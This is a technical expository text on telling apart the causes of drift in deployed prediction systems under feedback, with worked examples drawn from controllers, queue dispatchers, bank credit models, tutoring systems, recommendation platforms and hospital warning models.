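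Faithfulness can fail when two effects cancel. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, gives the example of exercise, which burns calories but also makes people hungry. If the direct effect is $\alpha$ and the effect through eating is $\beta\gamma$, the total effect is zero only when $\alpha = -\beta\gamma$. The standard defence of faithfulness, that such an exact balance is a coincidence with probability zero, is unconvincing for a thermostat because thermostats are built to produce that balance.

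Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated several simple control systems to show how badly faithfulness can fail. In one of them, a controller tries to hold a variable $P$ at a reference value $R$ by adjusting its output $O$, while a disturbance $D$ pushes $P$ around:

$$\frac{dO}{dt} = k(R - P), \qquad P = O + D$$

This controller keeps adjusting its output as long as $P$ differs from $R$, without ever measuring the disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds with $R = 0$, $P$ had a correlation of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, although both act on it directly. Kennaway treats values below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. The output and the disturbance had a correlation of −0.999, although the disturbance affects the output only through $P$. An analyst who looked for causes where correlations were strong would link the output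 to the disturbance and leave out $P$, which connects them.

The zero correlation between $O$ and $P$ follows from the first equation. With $R = 0$, $P$ equals $-\frac{1}{k}\frac{dO}{dt}$, so the average of $O$ times $P$ over a period of length $\tau$ is

$$-\frac{1}{k\tau}\int_0^\tau O\,\frac{dO}{dt}\,dt = -\frac{O(\tau)^2 - O(0)^2}{2k\tau}$$

As long as the output stays within bounds, both this and the average of $P$ shrink to zero as the period gets longer. The result holds for every positive $k$ that keeps the output bounded, so it doesn't depend on finely tuned parameters. Collecting more data only brings the correlation closer to zero. This is what Kennaway means by a robust violation of faithfulness.

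Measuring most of the disturbance does not help much either. $O + D$ would match $P$ exactly if an analyst could record all of $D$. But in a simulation where a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unrecorded, the correlation between $P$ and the output plus the recorded part was only 0.13. The correlation was low because the controller had made $P$ vary much less than the unrecorded part did.

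Even an experiment can mislead someone who doesn't know about the controller. Kennaway describes a candle that seems to cool the rest of the room when placed next to a thermostat. But experiments can also help detect a controller, because if a push that should move a variable barely moves it, something is probably counteracting the push.

Weinberger agrees that such failures are widespread but thinks they do little harm to causal inference. His main example is the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed with a pair of spinning balls. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and close the throttle. When the engine slows down, they drop and open it. A brief extra load therefore affects the engine's speed at first, but eventually the speed is uncorrelated with the load. The effect dies out along a single chain of causes rather than being cancelled by a second path, so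 the argument that exact cancellation is improbable does not apply.

In Weinberger's view, a causal model only has to suit its time scale. A model of the next few seconds should include the effect of a brief load on the engine's speed. A long-run model should leave that effect out, because a brief load has no effect on long-run speed, but it includes the effect of a lasting change in load, which does.

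This makes the sampling interval important for monitoring. In the tutoring loop with a persistence of 0.7, 70 percent of a one-day shock remains after a day, 8 percent after a week and about 0.002 percent after 30 days, so a daily log can show effects that a monthly one misses. Frequent sampling is not enough if the analyst looks only at correlations between simultaneous values, since Kennaway found that output and $P$ stayed uncorrelated even when disturbances were much faster than the controller. A detailed log would show that the output changes in proportion to $P$, but that is the controller's own rule, which the operator of an AI system usually already has.

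Weinberger's defence also leaves the operator's problem unsolved. A long-run model of the tutoring system would correctly treat the success rate as independent of how well prepared students are, so an operator who wants to know whether students have become less prepared needs a different variable.

### Effects that average out

Dependence can also fade without any controller. *When Dependence Disappears*, a philosophical paper on nonlinear systems, considers causes whose effect depends on a hidden state. If $Y_{t+1} = f(X_t, S_t)$ and nobody records the state $S$, the data show only an average over states:

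$$P(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t) = \int P(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t, S_t = s)\, d\mu(s)$$

where $\mu$ describes how much time the system spends in each state. In the paper's toy example, the number of predators affects the growth of prey in opposite directions during collapse and recovery. If the two phases last equally long, the effects can nearly cancel in the combined data. A tutoring system could have the same problem if harder exercises led confident students to ask harder questions and discouraged the others.

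The paper acknowledges that exact independence is rare, but its argument relies on finite samples, in which very weak dependence looks like none. Suppose the effect is $+1$ in 55 percent of cases and $-1$ in the rest, and that the cause and the noise both have variance 1. The correlation is then about 0.07, and an analyst needs roughly 1,600 observations for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The cause still affects the spread of the outcomes in this example, so a test that measures more than correlation could detect the connection with fewer observations. Recording whether each student was confident would also reveal it. This problem is therefore easier to fix than the identical records in the previous section, if the operator thinks of the right variable.

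### How a dispatcher hides a slow server

*Learning Service Slowdown using Observational Data* (Xu and Mendelson, 2025) proves that control can erase a change from a common monitoring statistic, and shows how to recover the change. In the paper's model, jobs arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, and a dispatcher assigns each to one of $K$ servers. A busy server completes an average of one job per unit of time if it is healthy and $\alpha$ jobs if it is slow, where $0 < \alpha < 1$. The operator has $N$ snapshots of the queue lengths at all servers and wants to know whether one server has slowed down, and if so, which.

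If the dispatcher assigns jobs at random, comparing average queues can reveal a slow server, since its queue should be longer. For example, if each server receives 0.4 jobs per unit of time, standard queueing formulas give a healthy server an average of 0.67 jobs, including the one in service, and a server at half speed an average of 4. But many systems use a rule such as join-the-shortest-queue, which sends each job to the server with the fewest jobs. When a server slows down, its queue starts to grow, the dispatcher sends it fewer jobs, and the queues even out again. Xu and Mendelson call this adaptive information erasure.

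Their first theorem covers average queue length and a broad class of other statistics that use each server's queue separately. The operator flags a server if its statistic exceeds every other server's by a fixed percentage. Reliability is the probability of a correct answer when there is a slow server or when there isn't, whichever is lower. Under join-the-shortest-queue, reliability falls to zero as the arrival rate approaches $K - 1 + \alpha$, the capacity that remains after the slowdown. This holds for any degree of slowdown and any fixed number of snapshots. Under heavy load, the queues become long but the differences between them stay small by comparison, so no server's statistic exceeds the others by the required percentage.

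The theorem concerns comparisons between servers. An operator may still notice that queues have grown everywhere, because a slowdown increases the system's load. If one of ten servers drops to half speed while nine jobs arrive per unit of time, the load rises from 90 to about 95 percent of capacity. But 5 percent more arrivals would raise it by about as much with every server healthy, so longer queues overall do not identify the cause.

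Xu and Mendelson instead count where the dispatcher would send the next job. For each snapshot, the operator applies the dispatcher's rule to the recorded queues and notes which server the dispatcher would pick, splitting the count between tied servers. The potential action statistic is the share of snapshots in which the dispatcher would pick a given server. On average, this equals the server's share of actual jobs.

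In a stable system each server must receive jobs as fast as it completes them. Near full load every server is almost always busy, so a healthy one completes one job per unit of time and a slow one completes $\alpha$. Their shares are therefore close to

$$\frac{1}{K-1+\alpha} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\alpha}{K-1+\alpha}$$

If one of ten servers runs at half speed, it gets about 5.3 percent of jobs and each of the others gets 10.5 percent. The ratio of these shares also gives the size of the slowdown. In simulations at 80 percent load, the ratio for a server at half speed was within about six percentage points of the true value.

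The test flags a server if its share is less than $(1+\alpha)/2$ times every other server's, a threshold halfway between no slowdown and the expected slowdown. Xu and Mendelson prove that under heavy load, with independent snapshots, the probability of error falls exponentially with the number of snapshots. Their guarantee is very conservative. For ten servers and a slowdown to 70 percent of normal speed, the formula requires about 185,000 snapshots for 95 percent reliability, but in their simulations at 95 percent load, 2,000 spaced snapshots were enough for high reliability. Queue averages did worse in most but not all of the simulated cases.

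The new statistic uses the same queue lengths as the old one, which lost the evidence by averaging each server's queue separately. In the tutoring loop, however, a world change and a user change gave the entire log the same distribution, so no statistic could have distinguished them. A better passive statistic can therefore reveal a hidden change if the competing explanations give the full log different distributions and the operator knows the control rule well enough to predict where the difference will appear.

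Xu and Mendelson also assume that healthy servers all work at the same speed, that at most one server is slow, and that it slowed down before the first snapshot. The operator has to know how large a slowdown to look for, although a test set for a small slowdown also worked for larger ones in simulations. The statistic is useless if the dispatcher ignores queue lengths, because its choices then contain no information about the servers.

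The same reasoning applies outside computing. When crowded emergency departments divert ambulances, a well-run hospital can look crowded because it takes in other hospitals' patients. Xu and Mendelson suggest looking at how often each hospital diverts patients and how many diverted patients it receives.

In the tutoring system, the equivalent is to monitor exercise difficulty as well as the success rate. If the system's rule has not changed and the exercises are getting easier, something is making students do worse. They may have arrived less well prepared, or they may have come to depend on the system's hints. The exercise log shows the hidden change, but not whether the system or something outside it was the cause.

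### Influence without drift

A system can also influence people strongly without causing drift. Its influence is the gap between what happens and what would have happened under other outputs, and if that gap stays constant, it adds nothing to the drift. This can happen with a frozen model whose users adapted to it long ago, or with a model retrained weekly that has reached a stable point.

A stable point is a state in which the model fits the data that it itself brings about. In terms of Perdomo and colleagues' distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, a stable model satisfies

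$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\,[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a data point $z$. Retraining on data collected under $\theta^*$ gives $\theta^*$ again.

Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers it predicts are riskier, and the higher interest causes more of them to default. In one group, 6 percent would default if the bank ignored risk when setting rates, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point to the default rate. If the bank first predicts 6 percent, 9 percent default. It retrains and predicts 9 percent, and 10.5 percent default. After the next retraining, 11.25 percent default. Each round halves the remaining distance to 12 percent. Once the bank predicts 12 percent, 12 percent default, and retraining changes nothing. The monitor then shows no drift and no prediction error, although the bank's predictions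 cause half of the defaults.

The records would look the same if 12 percent of borrowers were going to default anyway and predictions had no effect, or if only 1.2 percent would have defaulted without the predictions and each percentage point in the predicted default rate added 0.9 points to the actual rate, since $1.2 + 0.9 \times 12 = 12$. The model could therefore be causing none, half or 90 percent of the defaults without the monitor raising an alarm. Even a detector built for performative drift can fail once the loop has reached a stable point.

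Records from before the stable point may be more informative. If the bank kept data from the first rounds, it would see the rise from 9 to 10.5 to 11.25 percent. Feedback would produce this rise, but a worsening economy could too. An operator who starts monitoring after the loop has settled has no such records.

An outside shock can restart the drift. If the underlying default rate rises from 6 to 7 percent, defaults first rise from 12 to 13 percent, and retraining then raises them to 14. One point of that increase would have happened without retraining, and the retrained predictions cause the other. If each predicted point adds 0.9 points to defaults instead of 0.5, the same shock eventually raises defaults by ten points. Two banks with identical records at the stable point can therefore see very different increases in defaults from the same recession.

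## Assumptions under which passive records are enough

If nothing limits how default risk may depend on a borrower's features, two banks can have identical records and very different effects on their borrowers. An analyst who assumes such a limit can sometimes recover the effect of the predictions from an ordinary log. This is worth trying because experiments are often unavailable. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation keeps lenders from assigning interest rates at random, and Cheng and colleagues note that outside investigators may be unable to experiment on a platform.

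### A model more complex than the relation it affects

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give an example with a single feature $x$. The deployed model predicts $\hat y = \gamma x^2 + \xi x$, and the average outcome is $\alpha x + \beta \hat y$. Here $\alpha$ is the natural relation between feature and outcome, and $\beta$ is the effect of the prediction. Substitution gives

$$\alpha x + \beta(\gamma x^2 + \xi x) = (\alpha + \beta\xi)\,x + \beta\gamma\,x^2$$

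The log reveals the two coefficients on the right, and the operator knows $\gamma$ and $\xi$ from the model. Any other pair $\alpha', \beta'$ that fits the log must satisfy

$$\alpha' + \beta'\xi = \alpha + \beta\xi, \qquad \beta'\gamma = \beta\gamma$$

If $\gamma > 0$, the equation on the right gives $\beta' = \beta$, and the other then gives $\alpha' = \alpha$, so the solution is unique. If $\gamma = 0$, the equation on the right reduces to $0 = 0$, which leaves one equation for two unknowns, as in the tutoring loop.

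Because the model's predictions are curved in $x$, the log is enough to distinguish a change in the world from a change in how strongly people react. Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\xi = 1$, so that the average outcome is $1.5x + 0.1x^2$, and the coefficient of $x$ later rises to 1.7. If the world changed and $\alpha$ rose to 1.2, the coefficient of $x^2$ is still 0.10. If people began to react more strongly and $\beta$ rose to 0.7, the coefficient of $x^2$ is 0.14.

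Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version. The natural relation must belong to a known class of functions that is closed under addition, such as straight lines, and the effect of the prediction must be linear and add to the natural relation. The log is then enough to identify the effect if the deployed model is not a multiple of any function in the class. They call such a model overparameterised, meaning that it is more complex than the natural relation, whatever its number of parameters. The result also holds for a nonlinear reaction if the transformed predictions remain linearly independent of the natural relation.

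The operator can see how complex the model is by looking at it, but it is much harder to check that the natural relation is simple. If predictions had no effect at all and the natural relation were $1.5x + 0.1x^2$, the log would be the same as in the example above. An analyst who assumed that the natural relation was a straight line would still report $\beta = 0.5$, with a perfect fit.

If the model's predictions also contain a cubic term, they allow a partial test of the assumption. Under the assumption, the coefficients of $x^2$ and $x^3$ have the same ratio in the outcome as in the predictions, so a different ratio refutes it. A matching ratio is only weak support, because a model trained to predict an outcome tends to reproduce whatever curve the outcome already had.

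Retraining can also remove the tracer. If the operator repeatedly refits the model to plenty of data from its own deployment, each round replaces $\gamma$ with $\beta\gamma$ and $\xi$ with $\alpha + \beta\xi$, the coefficients of the outcome. With $\beta = 0.5$, the curvature falls from 0.2 to 0.1 to 0.05. The standard error of the estimated effect is inversely proportional to $\gamma$, so each round roughly quadruples the data needed for a given precision. At the stable point, the model's prediction and the average outcome are both $2x$, so the new data cannot separate $\alpha$ from $\beta$. The operator could still separate them using logs from the early rounds, if those logs were kept and the world has not changed since.

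### Jumps at a cut-off

Passive records can be enough when a system puts cases into categories, such as high and low risk, as many do. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the average outcome is $g_1(x) + g_2(\hat y)$, that $x$ varies continuously, that $g_1$ is smooth, and that the prediction $\hat y$ takes at least two separate values. The prediction is constant between cut-offs, so any slope in the outcome there must come from $g_1$. Because $g_1$ is smooth, any jump at a cut-off must come from $g_2$. Adding up the slopes and jumps recovers both functions, even though the model is deterministic.

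Suppose a bank charges a higher interest rate to everyone whose risk index is above 50. Among borrowers just below the cutoff, 8 percent default, and among those just above it, 11 percent do, so the higher interest rate adds three percentage points. If the figures a year later are 10 and 13 percent, the effect of the interest rate is unchanged and something else raised defaults by two points in both groups. If they are 8 and 13 percent, the effect has grown to five points.

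Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. It normally gives the effect only for cases near the cut-off. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues can extend the three points to a borrower with an index of 90 because they assume that the two effects add up. This assumption, called separability, would be wrong if high rates hurt risky borrowers more. It also matters for drift, because the same interest rate may be harder to pay in a recession. The jump would then grow because of the economy, even if borrowers were as careful as before.

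An analyst can check some of this in the records. If the bank once moved its cut-off, the analyst can see whether the jump moved with it and stayed the same size. Borrowers' other characteristics, such as age, should not jump at the cut-off, and borrowers should not cluster on one side of it.

Feedback can cause such crowding. Applicants who learn where the cut-off is may rearrange their finances to end up just below it, and those who succeed are probably better with money than those who do not. Training causes a different problem, because a model such as a decision tree places its cut-offs where outcomes differ most. If defaults drop at 65 because pensions start, the tree is likely to split there, and the jump at 65 will combine the effect of pensions with the effect of the bank's rates.

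### The census experiment

The simulation with census incomes, which failed when the old model's predictions almost equalled the natural part of the outcome, also tested these two remedies. If $n(x)$ is that natural part, the average outcome is $n(x) + \beta\hat y$. The forecaster with the predictions as an extra feature learned $(1+\beta)\hat y$, and the one without them learned $(1+\beta)\,n(x)$.

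Under a new model $f_{\text{new}}$, the forecaster that uses the predictions as an extra feature is wrong by $n(x) - f_{\text{new}}(x)$, whatever $\beta$ is. The forecaster without that feature is wrong by $\beta$ times that amount. Adding the predictions therefore doubled the error when $\beta = 0.5$, and introduced all of it when $\beta = 0$, since the forecaster without them was correct.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then changed how the old model made its predictions. In one version they gave it squares and products of the features, which made it more complex than $n(x)$. In another they rounded its outputs to four values. With either change, the forecaster with the extra feature did as well under the new model as one trained on data from that model.

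They also gradually varied the size of the deployed model, a neural network, while a small network with three hidden units generated the natural part of the outcome. Recording the predictions began to help clearly once the deployed network was the larger of the two. With 5,000 training records, however, the error and its variance grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old model's. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend using such estimates for small updates, not for predicting what a very different model would do.

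The simulated outcomes satisfied the assumptions by construction, and the forecaster could represent the true relation. The experiment therefore supports the estimation method, but it does not show whether outcomes for real borrowers or students satisfy the same assumptions.

Passive records can capture effects between neighbours that some experiments miss. Suppose a person's outcome rises by 0.4 for each unit of their own prediction and by 0.2 for each unit of their neighbours' average prediction. An experiment that changes one person's prediction at a time measures only the 0.4. But a model update changes everyone's predictions, and its effect is 0.6 if neighbours receive the same predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that a log is enough to recover the 0.6 in that case, provided one of the identifying conditions above also holds. The estimate applies only to new models that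 also give neighbours the same predictions.

### Delays and controllers with memory

The tutoring loop became identifiable when the system responded to the input of two days earlier. Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, worked out how much delay or memory is necessary. They consider one input and one output, linear feedback that is free of noise and does not change, and no outside signal. In the form that Gustavsson and colleagues give a year later, the process is identifiable if and only if

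$$\max(n_f - n_b,\; n_g + k - n_a) - n_p \ge 0$$

In the tutoring system, $n_a$ is the number of past days whose questions directly affect tomorrow's questions, $n_b$ is the number of past days whose exercises directly affect them, and $k$ is any extra delay before users react. The system uses today's input, $n_g$ earlier inputs, and $n_f$ of its own earlier outputs. The last term, $n_p$, is zero when the disturbances are independent over time. It can be positive when they are not, which makes the condition harder to meet.

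The original loop has $n_a = n_b = 1$ and zeros elsewhere, so the left side is −1 and identification fails. Now let the system also use yesterday's input, $\hat y_t = w_0 x_t + w_1 x_{t-1}$. The left side becomes zero, which is enough, and substitution shows why:

$$x_{t+1} = (a + \beta w_0)\,x_t + \beta w_1\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

The operator divides the coefficient of $x_{t-1}$ by $w_1$ to get $\beta$, then uses the other coefficient to get $a$. The sufficient condition from Hu and colleagues is stricter by one step and does not cover this case. An extra day's delay in the users' reaction would have the same benefit as the system's extra day of memory.

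Very good control makes identification harder here as well. Gustavsson and colleagues apply the condition to a minimum-variance controller, which keeps the process as steady as any controller can. Identification then requires the extra delay $k$ to be longer than the time over which the disturbance stays correlated. One extra step is enough if disturbances are independent, but more are needed if each is spread over several steps.

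For a real chatbot, $n_a$ and $n_b$ are hard to know. The condition requires the system's memory, plus any delay, to be at least as long as the users' memory. A chatbot may use thousands of words of the current conversation, but its users remember last month's conversations, have habits and follow a calendar. Gustavsson and colleagues found that an analyst cannot in general use the log to check afterwards whether the assumed order was right. An analyst who sets the users' memory too short gets a unique answer that may be wrong.

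With several loops, the analyst must also know which signals affect which. Weerts, Van den Hof and Dankers (2016), in *Identifiability of linear dynamic networks*, give an example with three signals and no disturbances. One known outside signal enters at signals 1 and 3, and another enters at signal 2. If signal 1 drives 2 and signal 2 drives 3, the data determine every link. If signal 1 drives 3 and signal 3 drives 2, then signal 3 is an exact function of signal 1, and the analyst cannot tell from the data which of them drives signal 2. The analyst makes the same assumptions in both cases, so whether those assumptions are enough depends on which network is the true one.

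More flexible models have not removed the need for outside information. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) uses neural networks to identify nonlinear processes in a feedback loop. The method relies on a known controller and injects a random signal into the loop to make the data informative.

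### Natural variation in user behaviour

Cheng and colleagues use variation that arises without anyone's intervention. A rise in the price of Bitcoin, for instance, may lead many people to watch videos about cryptocurrency, regardless of what the platform had recommended to them. If the platform responds to such shocks in a suitable way, its later recommendations differ between otherwise similar users, and an analyst can compare what those users do next.

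Their model of consumption $x$ and recommendations $u$ is

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}) + g(u_{t-1}) + \xi_t, \qquad u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_{t-1})$$

where the shocks $\xi_t$ are independent over time. Because consumption depends only on the previous step, an analyst who wants to estimate steerability has to hold just one past period of consumption fixed, not a user's whole history. This makes overlap much easier to achieve.

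The tutoring system illustrates this if each output also depends on the previous one, $\hat y_t = 0.5x_t + 0.5\hat y_{t-1}$. Two students both ask questions of difficulty 2 today. Yesterday one received an exercise of difficulty 0 and the other received one of difficulty 2, because their earlier histories differed. Today they receive exercises of difficulty 1 and 2. With $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$, their questions tomorrow will average 1.4 and 1.8. The difference of 0.4 is the students' reaction to one extra unit of difficulty. In the notation of Söderström and colleagues, this system has $n_f = n_b = 1$, so it also meets their condition.

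Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two consecutive periods are enough and that a single shock generally is not. A single shock would determine both today's question and today's exercise, so students with the same question would again receive the same exercise. Each shock must also be able to take any value, and the platform must respond to consumption strongly enough to pass the variation on.

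This approach suits the study of drift on a large platform because it compares many users rather than many dates, so the equations have to stay the same only for the few periods that each comparison covers. A platform with millions of users could estimate its steerability in March and again in September. A rise would mean that users had become more responsive to recommendations. If steerability stayed the same while consumption shifted and the recommendation rule did not change, the cause would more likely be outside the platform.

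An operator can check from the log how the platform responds, and can also partly test the one-step assumption. If it holds, consumption two periods ago should not help predict consumption in the next period once the latest consumption and recommendation are known. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that platforms retrain on recent data daily or even hourly, and that an analyst can add long-term habits to the description of a user's current state.

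The independence of the shocks is more fragile. Suppose the difficulty of students' questions has no carry-over of its own ($a = 0$) and students react with $\beta = 0.4$, but a quarter of each day's shock lasts into the next day because an exam is approaching. With the tutoring rule above, the questions then follow exactly the equation

$$x_{t+1} = 0.35\,x_t + 0.2\,\hat y_t + e_{t+1}$$

with independent $e$. An analyst would conclude that the carry-over is 0.35 and the reaction only 0.2, and the test for longer memory would find nothing wrong. If the shocks had been independent before exam season, the log would seem to show that students' reaction to the exercises had halved. Only the persistence of outside events would have changed. Cheng and colleagues note that they could relax the independence assumption somewhat, but shocks that last in this way are enough to mislead the analyst.

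Exams and news stories often last more than a day, so this is a serious limitation for daily data. Longer periods reduce it, but they also give users more time to react within a period, which the equations do not allow for.

### Attributing a change to one mechanism

A different approach starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, split the joint distribution of all variables into one part for each variable given its direct causes:

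$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{causes of } x_i)$$

Each factor is a mechanism. The method is to estimate every mechanism before and after the drift, replace the old mechanisms with the new ones, and calculate how much each replacement contributes to the overall change.

Suppose a fifth of the questions to a chatbot are hard, and it answers 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones correctly. Its overall success rate is 82 percent. Later, two fifths of the questions are hard and success on hard questions has fallen to 30 percent, so the overall rate is 66 percent. If the analyst updates the mix of questions before the success rate on hard ones, the change in mix accounts for 8 of the 16 percentage points lost. If the analyst updates the mix last, it accounts for 12. Budhathoki and colleagues average over all orders, which gives the Shapley value. Here it assigns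 10 points to the mix and 6 to performance on hard questions.

*A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution* (2026) states that the method requires a correct causal graph with no cycles. A feedback loop can meet the requirement about cycles if the analyst draws a separate node for each variable on each date, with an arrow from today's question to today's answer and another from today's answer to tomorrow's question.

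This graph still does not separate the world from the users. In the tutoring loop, tomorrow's question has a single mechanism, $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, \hat y_t)$, which contains both the carry-over $a$ and the reaction $\beta$, so a change in either number changes the same mechanism. Since $\hat y_t$ is always $w x_t$, the log doesn't determine the mechanism for any other combination of questions and exercises. The method can attribute drift to a changed model, because the model's rule is a separate mechanism. To separate the world from the users, the analyst would need a recorded variable that stands for outside events, such as the school timetable.

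Analysts who do not know the causal graph can try to learn it from the drift. *Causal Discovery with General Non-Linear Relationships Using Non-Linear ICA* (2019) describes CD-NOD, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. CD-NOD adds time to the data as an extra variable. If a variable still depends on time after the analyst accounts for the other variables, its mechanism has probably changed. To find the direction of an arrow, the method assumes that causes change independently of the way they produce effects. For example, rain makes roads wet, and a rainier year changes how often it rains but not what rain does to a road. If the analyst treated wet roads as the cause instead, the frequency of wet roads and the probability of rain given a wet road would change together.

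*Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes* (2019) applies this method to simulated and real data, including time series. On these data, the method recovers causal links and their directions and detects which mechanisms change.

Retraining breaks the assumption that mechanisms change independently. In the scheme that Perdomo and colleagues study, each new model is fitted to data produced under the previous model, so a change in the data leads to a change in the model. If a recession makes more borrowers default, the rise in defaults changes the bank's scoring rule at the next retraining. CD-NOD could treat this dependence as evidence that an arrow points the wrong way.

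Shapley values can still be computed in this situation, but they are easy to misread. In the earlier example of a bank at its stable point, a recession raised the underlying default rate by one point, and retraining then raised defaults by another. The method would assign one point to the borrowers' mechanism and one to the scoring rule. This correctly describes which mechanisms changed, but the scoring rule would not have changed without the recession, so in that sense the recession caused both points.

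The analyst can repair the graph by treating the model's parameters as a variable caused by the training data. The training procedure is then the mechanism, and it stays constant through ordinary retraining. This works well in theory, but each retraining provides only one observation of the parameters, so a bank that retrains monthly would have twelve a year.

The data can test part of a graph, because a missing arrow usually implies that two variables are independent once others are held fixed. But controllers can produce misleading independences, as the thermostat does. Testing whether mechanisms change independently requires many changes, but an operator investigating one episode of drift has only one.

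### Patterns in simulated drift

An operator might not need to identify the cause of drift formally if different causes changed a monitor's statistics in recognisably different ways. Barboza and colleagues looked for such differences using CaDrift, a generator they built to produce data with a chosen kind of drift. They sort drift by the part of the causal graph that changes. They ran CaDrift on three hand-made graphs, with 20,000 samples per stream and a change every 2,000. They measured, in windows of 200 samples, how far the input distribution and the relation between inputs and outcome had moved. They also tracked the accuracy of a classifier that kept learning from the stream. The table gives their results.

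| Kind of drift | What changes | Input distribution | Relation to outcome | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | A variable with no causes in the graph | Moves | Moves | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | How an intermediate variable responds to its causes | Moves | Moves | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | A common cause of a feature and the outcome | Moves | Moves | Moderate |
| Target | How the outcome responds to its causes | No change | Moves | Moderate to high |
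| Structural | Which arrows exist | Varies | Varies | Varies |

Barboza and colleagues conclude that each kind of drift has a characteristic signature. Target drift is distinguishable because the relation between inputs and outcome changes while the inputs' distribution does not. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift are much harder to distinguish from one another, because all three change both statistics and cause overlapping ranges of accuracy loss. The loss also depends on the classifier and the graph. In one graph, some of the observed features were effects of the outcome. The classifier relied on them, and target drift with linear relations caused no substantial loss.

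CaDrift also has no feedback from the model. It takes a graph without cycles and a schedule that fixes in advance what will change and when. The classifier learns from the stream, but its predictions never affect later data, so the experiment did not test whether changes the model causes in users have a signature.

The taxonomy classifies drift by where in the causal graph a change occurs, so its categories do not single out feedback as the cause. If a bank's scores begin to influence defaults, the graph gains an arrow, which is structural drift. If borrowers react more strongly to the same scores, that is target drift. If the scores change who applies, the inputs drift in a way that looks exogenous to anyone who left the scores out of the graph. An economic crisis could cause changes in the same places, and an operator needs to know the cause as well as the location.

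Barboza and colleagues' analysis of confounders raises another problem for measuring users' reactions. Suppose experienced users react to a recommendation with a strength of 0.2 and new users with 0.8. If the share of new users rises from a quarter to a half, the average reaction rises from 0.35 to 0.5, although nobody reacts differently. Even a correct estimate of the average effect can therefore drift because the mix of users changed. An analyst who has recorded how long each person has been a user can estimate the two groups' reactions separately.

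They note that distinct signatures do not mean an observer can identify which mechanism changed, and that real environments rarely satisfy the necessary assumptions. They used CD-NOD to infer a graph from 22,656 half-hourly records of an electricity market, and treated the result as an approximation. A graph without cycles also cannot show price and demand affecting each other within the same half hour.

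The assumptions differ in what they identify and in how far a log can test them:

| Assumption | What it identifies | Can the log test it? |
|---|---|---|
| The natural relation is simpler than the deployed model, and the effect of predictions is linear and additive | The effect of predictions on outcomes, separately from the natural relation | The model's complexity, yes. The simplicity of the natural relation, only in part |
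| Outputs are discrete, the natural relation is smooth, and the two effects add up | The effect of moving a case from one category to another. Without additivity, only near the cut-off | In part, through crowding, jumps in other characteristics and past moves of the cut-off |
| The loop is linear and of known order, with enough delay or memory in the controller | Carry-over and users' reaction, separately | The controller's memory, yes. The order of the process, generally not |
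| Independent shocks move users, the platform passes them on, and consumption depends additively on the previous step only | How strongly recommendations steer consumption | The platform's response, yes. One-step memory, in part. Independence of the shocks, not always |
| The causal graph is correct and its mechanisms change independently | Which mechanism changed, including the model's rule. World and users stay mixed if they share a mechanism | Some missing arrows, yes. Independent change, only with many episodes of drift |

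## Monitoring hospital prediction models that change treatment

Hospitals offer a better chance than most settings of finding the cause of drift, because clinicians usually react to a model's output by choosing a treatment, and the hospital records it. The tutoring log had no separate record of how users reacted. But the treatment also changes the outcomes the hospital uses to check its model, so a model that helps patients can appear to be failing.

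### How a correct warning becomes a false alarm

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns of low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. When clinicians see a high score, they give fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the patient's blood pressure never falls, and the hospital's records contain a warning with no event after it. An analyst who later compares warnings with events will count this as a false alarm, although the patient was in danger.

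Suppose a model flags 200 patients. Without extra treatment, 120 of them would have the event it predicts, so its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the event, is 60 percent. Clinicians then start to see the flags and give 150 of the flagged patients, picked at random, a treatment that prevents two thirds of events. Of the 150 treated patients, 90 would have had the event without treatment, and 30 still do. Of the 50 untreated patients, 30 have it. The measured PPV is now 60 out of 200, or 30 percent, although neither the model nor the disease has changed.

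| | Events among 200 flagged | False alarms | Measured PPV | Events among 800 others | Event rate, flagged and treated | Event rate, flagged and untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians do not see the flags | 120 | 80 | 60% | 40 | – | 60% |
| Clinicians treat 150 flagged patients, and treatment works | 60 | 140 | 30% | 40 | 20% | 60% |
| Clinicians treat 150 flagged patients to no effect, and flagged patients' risk has halved | 60 | 140 | 30% | 40 | 30% | 30% |

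A log of flags and outcomes looks the same whether the treatment worked or the patients' underlying risk halved. Logging treatments as well distinguishes the two explanations, because flagged patients who went untreated still have a 60 percent event rate if only treatment changed.

This comparison depends on how clinicians chose whom to treat. If they had left untreated the 50 flagged patients who looked healthiest, perhaps only 10 of those (20 percent) would have had the event, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated. If clinicians had treated all 200, there would be no untreated flagged patients to examine.

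### Retraining on treated patients

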